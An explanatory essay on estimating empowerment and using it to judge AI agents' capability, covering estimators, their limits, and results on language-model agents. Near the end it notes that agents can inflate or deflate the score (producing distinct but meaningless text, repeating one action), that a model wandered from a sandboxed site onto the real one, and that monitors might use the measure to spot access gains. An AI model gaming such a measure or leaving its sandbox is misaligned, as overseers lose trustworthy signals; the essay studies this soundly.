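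These methods estimate mutual information under the mix of actions in the records. To estimate capacity, the analyst estimates the probability of each outcome after each action and runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on those probabilities. The algorithm then gives more weight to actions whose few recorded results happen to look distinctive. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which sparse records contain a different outcome for every action, so the estimated capacity is the logarithm of the number of actions. With a hundred actions tried once each, the estimate could be 6.64 bits even if the agent had no control. They add that a popular estimator based on the distances between neighbouring samples doesn't suit empowerment, because it needs a fixed mix of actions and the algorithm changes the mix in every round.

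### Outcomes that vary smoothly

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so its records contain few repeats to count. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone first fit a model to the records. For each action, they use Gaussian processes to predict how each part of the state will change. Gaussian processes are a flexible kind of curve-fitting that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. They then chain the one-step predictions to cover several steps, draw sample outcomes, and run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on those samples.

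Each prediction in the chain starts from the average result of the previous one and ignores its uncertainty. Jung and colleagues say this tends to understate the variance, though they consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use. Over longer horizons the error could matter, because understated noise makes outcomes look easier to tell apart and so raises the estimate. Sometimes the analyst supplies all the noise. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' paper, used the method on a cart and pole that moved without randomness. It added noise only to calculate empowerment, so the number of bits depended on the noise chosen.

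The computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences, and according to Salge and colleagues it was too slow to run on a working robot. Their faster method assumes that small changes in action have proportional effects. For one action a and one outcome s, it treats the world near the present state as

s = g a + z

where z is Gaussian noise with variance N, and g is the sensitivity, or how far the outcome moves per unit of action. If the actions have variance P, the outcomes have variance g²P + N. A Gaussian quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log2 (2πe v), so the capacity is

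C = ½ log2 [2πe (g²P + N)] − ½ log2 (2πe N) = ½ log2 (1 + g²P/N)

The analyst can estimate g and N by fitting a straight line to the records. The slope is g, and the scatter around the line gives N. Suppose a push of one unit moves an upright pole by 5 degrees and a hanging pole by half a degree, with noise of 1 degree and pushes of typical size 1. The capacity is then 2.35 bits for the upright pole and 0.16 bits for the hanging one.

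When there are several actions and outcomes, g becomes a matrix of sensitivities. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions, each with its own sensitivity σ. The total capacity is the sum of ½ log2 (1 + σ²P/N) over the directions, with P divided among them to make the sum as large as possible. If one direction has a sensitivity of 5, another has 0.5, and N is 1, then with a total P of 1 the sum is largest when all of it goes to the more sensitive direction. With a total of 10, about 7 goes to the more sensitive direction and 3 to the other, for a capacity of 4.13 bits.

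The straight line is a poor approximation near walls, doors and anything else that changes abruptly. An agent standing against a wall can step away from it, but a slope measured from those steps implies that the agent can also step through the wall. If a door's code is 37, typing 35 instead of 34 changes nothing, so the slope is zero, even though typing 37 would give the agent a choice of 32 rooms. The approximation can also fail on smooth curves. If the outcome is the square of the action, the slope at zero is zero, so the method misses the agent's control over how large the outcome is. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation blurs sudden gains in freedom, which empowerment is otherwise good at finding, and they derive no limits on its error.

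### Guessing the action from the outcome

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) train a neural network, called a decoder, to guess an agent's actions from where it started and where it ended up. This avoids modelling the world. If the guesses are good, the actions must have affected where the agent ended up.

To turn the guesses into bits, we start from

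I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A | S) is the average of −log2 p(a | s), and p(a | s) is the true chance that action a came before outcome s. We don't know p, so we use the decoder's probability q(a | s) instead. This changes the average to

average of −log2 q(a | s) = H(A | S) + average relative entropy of p from q

Relative entropy is never negative, so the decoder can only overstate the uncertainty about the action, and therefore

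I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log2 q(a | s)

The two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The calculation needs only examples of what happened, not the probability of an outcome given an action.

Suppose an agent in the middle of the corridor uses five sequences equally often, one for each end cell, so H(A) is 2.32 bits. A perfect decoder gives a score of 2.32 bits. One that assigns 60% to the right sequence and 10% to each of the others gives 2.32 + log2 0.6, or 1.58 bits. An agent at the end of the corridor with a perfect decoder also scores 1.58 bits, so an analyst who sees that score can't tell whether the agent has fewer options or the decoder needs more training. A decoder that guesses evenly gives 0, and one that confidently guesses wrong gives a negative score.

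The estimate can also be too high if the analyst scores the decoder on its training records. If every recorded outcome is slightly different, a large network can memorise which action came before each one. The analyst therefore needs to score the decoder on fresh records. The analyst also has to know or estimate H(A).

To get from mutual information to capacity, Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder on recent experience and making the agent favour action sequences that the decoder can recover from their results. Another network learns to predict the resulting empowerment of each state directly. That network is an approximation and its output can exceed the true value, so the final figure is no longer a strict lower bound.

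They compared the results with exact values in small worlds of up to 400 states, where the network's only input was images of 20 by 20 pixels. Empowerment was highest in the same places under both methods. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between the estimated and exact values was 1.00, but R², another measure of fit, was 0.90. The gap suggests that the estimates ranked the locations almost perfectly but were somewhat off in size. Exact values were not available for larger worlds with flowing lava or a predator, so the only evidence there is that the agent's behaviour looked sensible, as when it built a wall to stop the lava.

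### Picking out the real action

Contrastive estimation, often called InfoNCE, gives the network an easier job. Instead of working out the probability of every action, it only has to pick the real one from a list:

1. Take K recorded pairs of an action and its outcome.
2. For one outcome s, make a list of all K actions. One of them is the real one, and the others come from unrelated pairs.
3. The network gives each action a positive score w(a, s) for how well it fits the outcome, and training raises the real action's share of the total.
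4. Repeat for the other outcomes and average the results.

The estimate is

log2 K + average of log2 [ w(real action, s) / total of w over all K actions ]

The fraction is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0 and the estimate can't exceed log2 K. With 256 candidates, the ceiling is 8 bits. This is enough for the corridor, but an agent that carries the ten-digit notebook has 35.5 bits, and the list would need at least 50 billion candidates to measure all of them. Agents with 15 and 35 bits would both score about 8 with 256 candidates. If an estimate is close to log2 K, the analyst should therefore use a longer list.

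McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested several estimators on pairs of random quantities whose true mutual information they could calculate. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on 128 samples at a time, so the contrastive ceiling was 7 bits. Converted to bits, the results were:

| Method | Truth 6.0 | Truth 26.6 | Truth 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
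| Contrastive | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| MINE, another neural lower bound | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| Difference of entropies | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150 |

McAllester and Stratos used the true answers to tune every method, so these results are best cases. MINE's estimate passed 7 bits only because the method offers no firm guarantee on a finite sample, and they found it highly unstable. Their own proposal, the difference of entropies, fits one model to a quantity on its own and another to the same quantity given its partner, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. It was by far the most accurate method, but its result can be too high or too low, so it cannot serve as a guarantee.

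### The limit on guarantees

McAllester and Stratos prove that a ceiling of this kind applies to any method that guarantees a lower bound without assumptions about the world. If a method's bound is valid at least 99% of the time in every possible world, then with N samples it will almost always report at most 2 log2 N + 7.2 bits (2 ln N + 5 nats). Their result contradicts a theorem published with MINE, under which estimates would improve much faster with more samples, and they trace the mistake to a step in that theorem's proof.

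The notebook example shows why there is a limit. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 recorded entries, all different. They could come from an agent that can write any of 10 billion numbers, which is 33.2 bits. But an agent limited to 100 million numbers, or 26.6 bits, would also produce 1,000 entries with no repeats about 99.5% of the time, so a cautious analyst can't claim the higher figure.

McAllester and Stratos also prove a tighter limit of log2 N bits for methods that treat mutual information as the gap between two distributions and have to learn one of them from N samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for methods that learn both from samples. Under this limit, certifying 20 bits takes about a million (2²⁰) samples, whereas the general theorem requires only about 85. At 100 bits, though, even the general theorem requires about 90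 trillion.

An experimenter who chooses the agent's actions can avoid the limit, because it applies only to methods that assume nothing about where the actions came from. Suppose the experimenter gives the agent a random string of 20 binary digits to write down, so H(A) is exactly 20 bits. The only unknown in the decoder bound is then the average of log2 q, and McAllester and Stratos show that such an average can be estimated accurately from few trials if no single guess can lower it too much. Suppose also that a decoder fixed in advance puts 99% of its probability on the string it reads and spreads the rest over all possible strings. If it reads 1,000 strings correctly, the experimenter can be 99% sure of at least 18.6 bits, which is more than 1,000 records of unknown origin could certify.

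### Actions the agent never took

More records don't help to estimate the effect of an action the agent never tried. Suppose the records contain 10,000 trips along the corridor, all starting in the middle, and the agent chose right both times on every trip and always ended in cell 5. The records would be the same whether the agent could have reached any cell, with a capacity of 2.32 bits, or a conveyor belt carried it to cell 5 whatever it did, with a capacity of 0.

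Capacity depends on the chance of each outcome after every available action, but records cover only the actions that the agent took. They can therefore establish a minimum for capacity. If the tried actions give the agent 2 bits of control, its full capacity is at least 2 bits, because extra options never lower capacity. Records cannot establish a maximum, because they do not limit how much an untried action would add. For example, if a log shows 999 wrong codes entered at a door, the door may never open, or the one untried code may lead to 32 rooms.

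Jung and colleagues give an example in which 99 actions all have one result and a hundredth has another, so the capacity is 1 bit. If the agent picks among them uniformly at random in 1,000 trials, the unusual action comes up about ten times, which is enough to find it and calculate the capacity. In 100 trials, the unusual action has a 37% chance of never coming up.

A model can predict what untried actions would do only by assuming that they resemble tried ones. This may be reasonable for a motor that has run at speeds 1, 2 and 4 but not 3, but it is a bad assumption for a keypad. Jung and colleagues' model doesn't make this assumption, since it learns about each action only from the times the agent took it. Logs are enough to estimate effective empowerment, as Song and colleagues' EELMA does for language-model agents, but effective empowerment describes only what an agent did with its options.

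Records can also make an agent look more influential than it is. Suppose a light turns green at random half the time, and a door opens by itself whenever it does. If the agent walks up to the door when the light is green and stays away otherwise, its movements and the door share 1 bit of mutual information. If the analyst also recorded the light, they can compare only occasions with the same light, and the mutual information falls to zero. If the light wasn't recorded, the analyst has to intervene, for example by tossing a coin to decide when the agent walks up. The coin is independent of the light, so any remaining link between the agent's approach and the door must come from the approach.

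### Worlds with known answers

An analyst can look for these errors by running the whole procedure on worlds where the true capacity is known. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) proposes two worlds where it should be zero. In one, the world changes over time but only one action is available, and the calculated empowerment is 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps. In the other, an outside schedule sets the next state. The agent seems to have 1 bit of control if the analyst treats the schedule as the agent's action, but 0 bits if the schedule is part of the state.

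Tsiokos calculated these values from exact transition probabilities, so they test whether the analyst has described the actions properly, but not whether an estimator is accurate with limited records. Testing the estimator requires a world with many actions that do nothing. With only one action (A = 1), the upward bias (A − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) is zero, so counting gives the right answer however few samples there are.

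Testing an estimator also requires worlds where the agent has control, because an estimator that always returned zero would pass every null test. Jung and colleagues provide one with three states and two actions, where one state is a trap. From a state next to the trap, capacity is 1 bit at every horizon from one to five steps. The mutual information under random actions starts at 1 bit but drops to 0.19 bits by the fifth step, since most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. An estimator that returns 0.19 bits at five steps has measured the behaviour of a random agent instead of the capacity.

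The corridor, the buttons and the notebook supply further checks:

| World | True capacity | Error that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One available action | 0 bits | Counting all change as control |
| Ten disconnected buttons, 100 random states | 0 bits | Upward bias from too few samples |
| An outside schedule sets the result | 0 bits | Treating an outside cause as an action |
| Two buttons that swap 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | Too much or too little noise in the model |
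| Middle of the corridor, two steps | 2.32 bits | A weak decoder, or a poor mix of actions (2.20 bits) |
| The corridor with a ten-digit notebook | 35.5 bits | A ceiling such as log2 K |

The analyst should run these checks with the same number of samples as the real records, because counting passes the test with ten disconnected buttons when given a million trials but fails it when given a thousand.

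## Whether these numbers can guide capability analysis

An estimator can pass all these checks and still be a poor guide to capability, because the checks only concern control. *Capability analysis* means judging what an AI system is able to do, rather than what its testers asked it to do. To use effective empowerment for this, we need a reason to expect agents with more of it to achieve more, and evidence that they do.

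### The reward bound

The main reason is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, about a person who works alongside a machine:

√E ≤ (β / e) J

The formula guarantees that J, the person's average reward over many possible goals on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least e√E / β. E is the person's effective empowerment in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), added up over time with later steps discounted. β measures how strongly the person favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. If β is 10, an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.14, and 1 nat guarantees at least 0.27.

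The proof first assumes a very long horizon. A single action then has almost no direct effect on where the person ends up, which depends on the goal they are pursuing, so the action carries no more information about the distant future than about the goal. The proof then limits the information about the goal. If all actions would earn similar rewards, the person picks among them almost at random, and an observer learns little about the goal by watching. At such long horizons, effective empowerment measures how clearly someone's behaviour reflects a goal more than it measures their ability to steer the future.

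The theorem requires rewards to be spread evenly over states and every state to be reachable. According to the paper, other distributions of rewards would require a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want. Without one, a machine that maximises a person's options can work against that person. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child, which a good assistant shouldn't discourage even though it leaves the family fewer places to go on holiday.

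The theorem also assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the chance of an action rises exponentially with its value for the goal. This rules out the agent that always finishes one cell to the right of its target, which uses all 2.32 bits of the corridor and never succeeds. This assumption matters more for capability analysis because much of what a tester wants to find out is whether an agent's actions serve its goals.

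The paper also includes indirect evidence from simulations of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with no human players. Its machine learned to increase a simulated cook's effective empowerment without a model of the cook's goals. In one kitchen, the average score was 91 with this method, compared with 69 when the machine acted at random. The method from *AvE*, which estimates a person's control from the spread of random futures, scored 5 in the same kitchen. Two estimates of roughly the same quantity can therefore have very different effects.

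### A bound is not a ranking

Ji and colleagues prove a newer bound that doesn't need a very long horizon. Their agent has a set of plans, learns what the reward is and then uses the plan that suits it best. If the reward of each state is an independent Gaussian draw with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states, then

average reward of the best plan ≥ I / 2.02

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the plan and the later state. Suppose five plans lead to the five cells of the corridor. I is then ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which guarantees an average reward of 0.80. The true average is 2.60, so the guarantee is safe but loose. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the bound was tightest when the agent had strong control over a few distinguishable regions, and it loosened as the number of plans grew.

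A higher guarantee doesn't always mean a higher reward. Suppose one agent can reliably choose between two outcomes, which gives it 1 bit. A second agent can aim at any of three outcomes, but it hits its target only 80% of the time and lands on each of the other two 10% of the time, which gives it 0.66 bits. If the rewards are independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 1, the first agent averages 0.56 and the second 0.59. The second agent has less control over the future but does better on average because it has a third outcome to aim for. Ji and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that their theorem can't rank states.

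In continuous worlds, the link between control and benefit can disappear. A robot that can place a pen anywhere along a one-millimetre line, to the nearest nanometre, has about 20 bits of control. If the reward varies smoothly with the pen's position, every position earns nearly the same reward. Ji and colleagues prove that control can grow without limit while the benefit for smooth rewards stays as small as we like. They prove a similar result for uneven rewards, where an agent can control many things that nobody values, like the digits in the corridor notebook.

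### Measuring language-model agents

The theorems leave it to experiments to show whether effective empowerment tracks capability in practice. The main direct test is by Song and colleagues, who presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their estimator, EELMA, works from text:

1. An agent attempts many tasks. The program records what it saw, what it did and what it saw a random number of steps later.
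2. A language model turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers, and training gives similar numbers to different descriptions of one state.
3. A network scores how well the present text and the action together match the later text, compared with later texts from other runs. This is contrastive estimation. Another score uses the present text without the action.
4. The program subtracts the second score from the first and averages the differences, which leaves the information that the action adds.

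Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some error can remain unless training is perfect and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Some estimates are negative, although true mutual information can't be.

EELMA was first tested on two small worlds. GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, with 81 possible arrangements. In both worlds, effective empowerment could also be calculated by counting transitions between the true states. The two methods ranked the states in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

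Counting breaks down when the same state appears in many wordings, because it treats each sentence as a new state. To test EELMA on this problem, Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations. The average estimates, in bits, were:

| Method | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed wording (the reference) | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
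| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |

The evidence that EELMA is robust to rewording is good in the grid but contradictory in the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA lost nearly all the signal in the reworded Tower of Hanoi, where its average estimate was 0.27 bits too low, yet the paper's main text gives a typical error of only 0.127 bits. If both calculations weight the states equally, the typical error must be at least 0.27 bits.

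Changes that helped or hurt the agents in these worlds mostly moved estimated effective empowerment in the same direction. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. It rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Across these variations, agents with more effective empowerment tended to earn more reward.

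### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on sandboxed websites. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on three sites (GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin), and no clear relationship on the fourth, Shopping. The reward is discounted, so it is lower when an agent takes more steps.

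Four models are very few, and the reported correlations don't fit them. With four models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on in steps of 0.2. Values of 0.83 and 0.94 are what six points would give. The paper's own figures for the three OpenAI models also show more disagreement than the correlations suggest:

| Site | Order by effective empowerment | Order by discounted reward | Order by success rate |
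|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini |
| Reddit | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini | o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini | o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Shopping | GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | GPT-4o-mini, o3, GPT-4o |

On GitLab and Reddit, o3 and GPT-4o-mini swap places between the first two orders. Unless there are exact ties, that swap alone limits the correlation for four models to 0.8, wherever Qwen ranks. The ranking also depends on the choice of reward. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but GPT-4o took fewer steps and so earned more discounted reward. A tester who cares only whether the agent finishes the task would rank o3 above GPT-4o, although a difference of a few tasks could easily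 be due to chance.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents that call software tools. Song and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on it. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and ranked the models in the same order as reward. A random ranking of three models would match that order one time in six. Their pass rates on the 50 tasks ranged from 28% to 34%, a difference of only three tasks.

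The researchers also pooled the results from each benchmark and compared EELMA with simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was:

| Measure | Rank correlation with reward, WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
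| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that are new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA comes first in both columns, which supports the argument for subtracting variety that the agent doesn't control. But neither result is strong. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero about one time in seven in each case. Even that estimate assumes the points are independent, whereas each model appears several times.

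The pooled WebArena figure is also much lower than the figures for single sites. Some sites give every model a higher estimate, so estimates from different sites don't compare well. GPT-4o-mini had 0.50 bits on Shopping and GPT-4o had 0.46 bits on Shopping Admin, with almost equal rewards.

In a separate study, the agent had to log in before it could use the Shopping Admin site. Its estimated influence averaged 0.27 bits when it entered working credentials and −0.09 bits when it entered invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something, without a list of forbidden actions. This use is promising because it compares moments within one agent's behaviour without ranking agents. An overseer would still need to know how many harmless actions produce similar jumps.

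### Where the measure failed

On the Shopping site, effective empowerment was fairly high for every model but didn't predict reward. Song and colleagues think the difficulty there was reasoning about prices, though they didn't test this. An agent that can easily reach any product page can still give the wrong price range for a printer. The explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any task where the hard part is working out an answer that changes very little in the world.

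In 43 of 106 runs on a sandboxed copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit, apparently because it confused the two. It did poorly on the tasks, but its effective empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3, since it still controlled which pages it saw even when they were the wrong ones.

In the retail part of τ-bench, the ranking reversed. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller ones made up many tool calls, and each call produced its own error message. Because these messages depended on the agent's actions, EELMA counted them as control. As in the notebook problem, an agent can raise its score by producing distinct text that makes no difference to any customer.

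The models tested on the websites and in customer service date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests in small worlds also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023. The newest model is o3, so Song and colleagues' results don't show whether the relationship holds for the systems of late 2026. One reason to doubt a simple extrapolation is that an agent that completes nearly every task takes actions that depend mainly on the goals its testers gave it, so the variety of those goals limits its score. EELMA's formula doesn't use the goals, but a person or program still has to write them to get varied behaviour. A very capable agent with a narrow set of tasks could therefore score below a mediocre one with a broad set.

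### An earlier measure with a free choice in it

Researchers have faced a similar situation before, with a measure of intelligence that includes goals from the start. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's therefore counts about a millionth as much. The formula expresses Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they reached after surveying some 70 other definitions.

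Nobody can calculate this number because, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains, finding the shortest program would require knowing which programs stop, and no general method can determine that. Almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make almost the whole score depend on performance in the few simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify these weights.

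The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the *reference machine*. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that by changing the reference machine, they can bring any computable policy as close as they like to the highest score. They can also bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores best under the original definition, as close as they like to the lowest. One of their constructions gives great weight to an environment that behaves like an ordinary one until the agent departs from a chosen policy, and then gives no reward ever again. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". The reference machine has the same role here as the list of states in empowerment, where chaining a notebook to a desk made a dead end the most open cell in the corridor.

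Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, nevertheless turned the definition into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. They chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction for random events. The test writes programs by picking symbols at random, which makes short programs more likely without calculating K. Each program becomes an environment that gives the agent a reward between −100 and 100 at every step, and the agent's score is its average reward. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, which leaves about 90% of them. It also runs each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

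Legg and Veness report that the scores of the agents they tested behaved sensibly. They used only one reference machine, so this doesn't answer Leike and Hutter's later objection about the choice of machine. Others could repeat their comparison because the machine was published, the zero was known and both agents faced the same sample of programs. Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to matter for limited agents, but perhaps not enough to rule out a useful test. That is still a reasonable hope, because Leike and Hutter's machines are deliberately perverse.

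### Four tests of usefulness

A measure that depends on arbitrary choices can still be useful if it passes some practical tests. Its rankings should hold under reasonable changes to the list of states, the horizon and the available actions. It should predict success on tasks that weren't used to calculate it, and predict it better than measures that are easier to compute. Agents shouldn't be able to change their scores much without changing what they can do.

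EELMA has passed only a small part of the stability test. Song and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, which changed the estimates for the OpenAI models by a few hundredths of a bit. In the grid they also compared three text encoders, whose typical errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 bits. These checks concern the estimator and don't show whether GPT-4o would still come first on a website with a longer horizon, a shorter list of actions or a rule that merges pages with the same function.

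There is little evidence so far about whether effective empowerment predicts reward on new tasks. The WebArena correlations compare the two on the same sites, and partly on the same runs. A stricter test would estimate effective empowerment on one set of sites and tasks, then use it to predict how the models rank on another set before looking at the results. The published results give little reason for confidence that such predictions would hold across sites, since GPT-4o has the highest effective empowerment on all four sites but gets less reward than GPT-4o-mini on Shopping.

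EELMA compares better with simpler measures, beating all five in the pooled results. However, a tester usually has other information, such as the number of parameters, which is easy to look up and ranks the three Qwen models on the airline tasks exactly as EELMA does. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) proposes that a measure of intelligence should predict adaptation to new tasks better than parameter count or energy use does. The paper proposes this test for its own measure, which counts only information relevant to a system's survival or goals, and its worked example is a toy, but the test would suit EELMA too.

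Success rate is another alternative to EELMA's estimate. Training EELMA on WebArena runs adds only about 5% to the cost of collecting them, but anyone who has scored those runs already knows how often the agent succeeded. The estimate would be useful where there are many runs and nobody can score them.

It does worst on resistance to gaming. The retail agents raised their scores by accident, and an agent could do so on purpose by typing a random phrase into a search box that repeats it on the next page. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage gaming and unsafe exploration. An agent can lower its score even more easily, by repeating one action, so a low score is not evidence that a system is weak or safe.

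On present evidence, EELMA is better suited to finding moments in an agent's records worth examining than to ranking systems or certifying what they can't do.

### What a report should disclose

Because so many choices affect the result, a figure in bits means little without them. Suppose we test an agent at the locked door with 32 rooms behind it and 100 possible codes. We tell the agent which room to enter, and it may try 50 codes on each visit. A complete report might look like this:

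| What to disclose | The locked door |
|---|---|
| The agent | Name and version of the system, its instructions and its tools |
| The quantity | Effective empowerment: mutual information between the assigned room and the final location |
| What counts as a different result | 33 final locations, namely the 32 rooms and outside; the codes it typed don't count |
| Horizon | 51 steps: up to 50 codes and one choice of room |
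| Available actions | Typing a code and entering a room; no forcing the door and no calling for help |
| Boundary | The program is the agent; the keypad, any notes and any people belong to the environment |
| What the agent knows | Nothing about the code, which changes after every visit |
| Other agents | None; nobody bolts the door |
| Source of variety | We assign a room at random, each of the 32 being equally likely |
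| Estimator and data | Counting, over 10,000 independent visits |
| Result | 2.50 bits, give or take 0.05 |
| Check against zero | The same calculation on shuffled records gives about 0.07 bits |
| Other reasonable settings | One code: 0.05 bits. All 100 codes, or the right code supplied: 5 bits. Recording only "inside" or "outside": 0 bits |
| Independent evidence | The agent reached the assigned room on 50% of visits |

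The row on other settings shows how much the figure depends on our choices. The last row shows how often the agent reached the right room, which we can't work out from the bits alone.

If the result had been close to zero, we could have supplied the code and repeated the test, as with the agent that missed the exit. If the result had stayed near zero, we still would not have known whether the agent could enter the rooms, and we would have needed to say so in the report.
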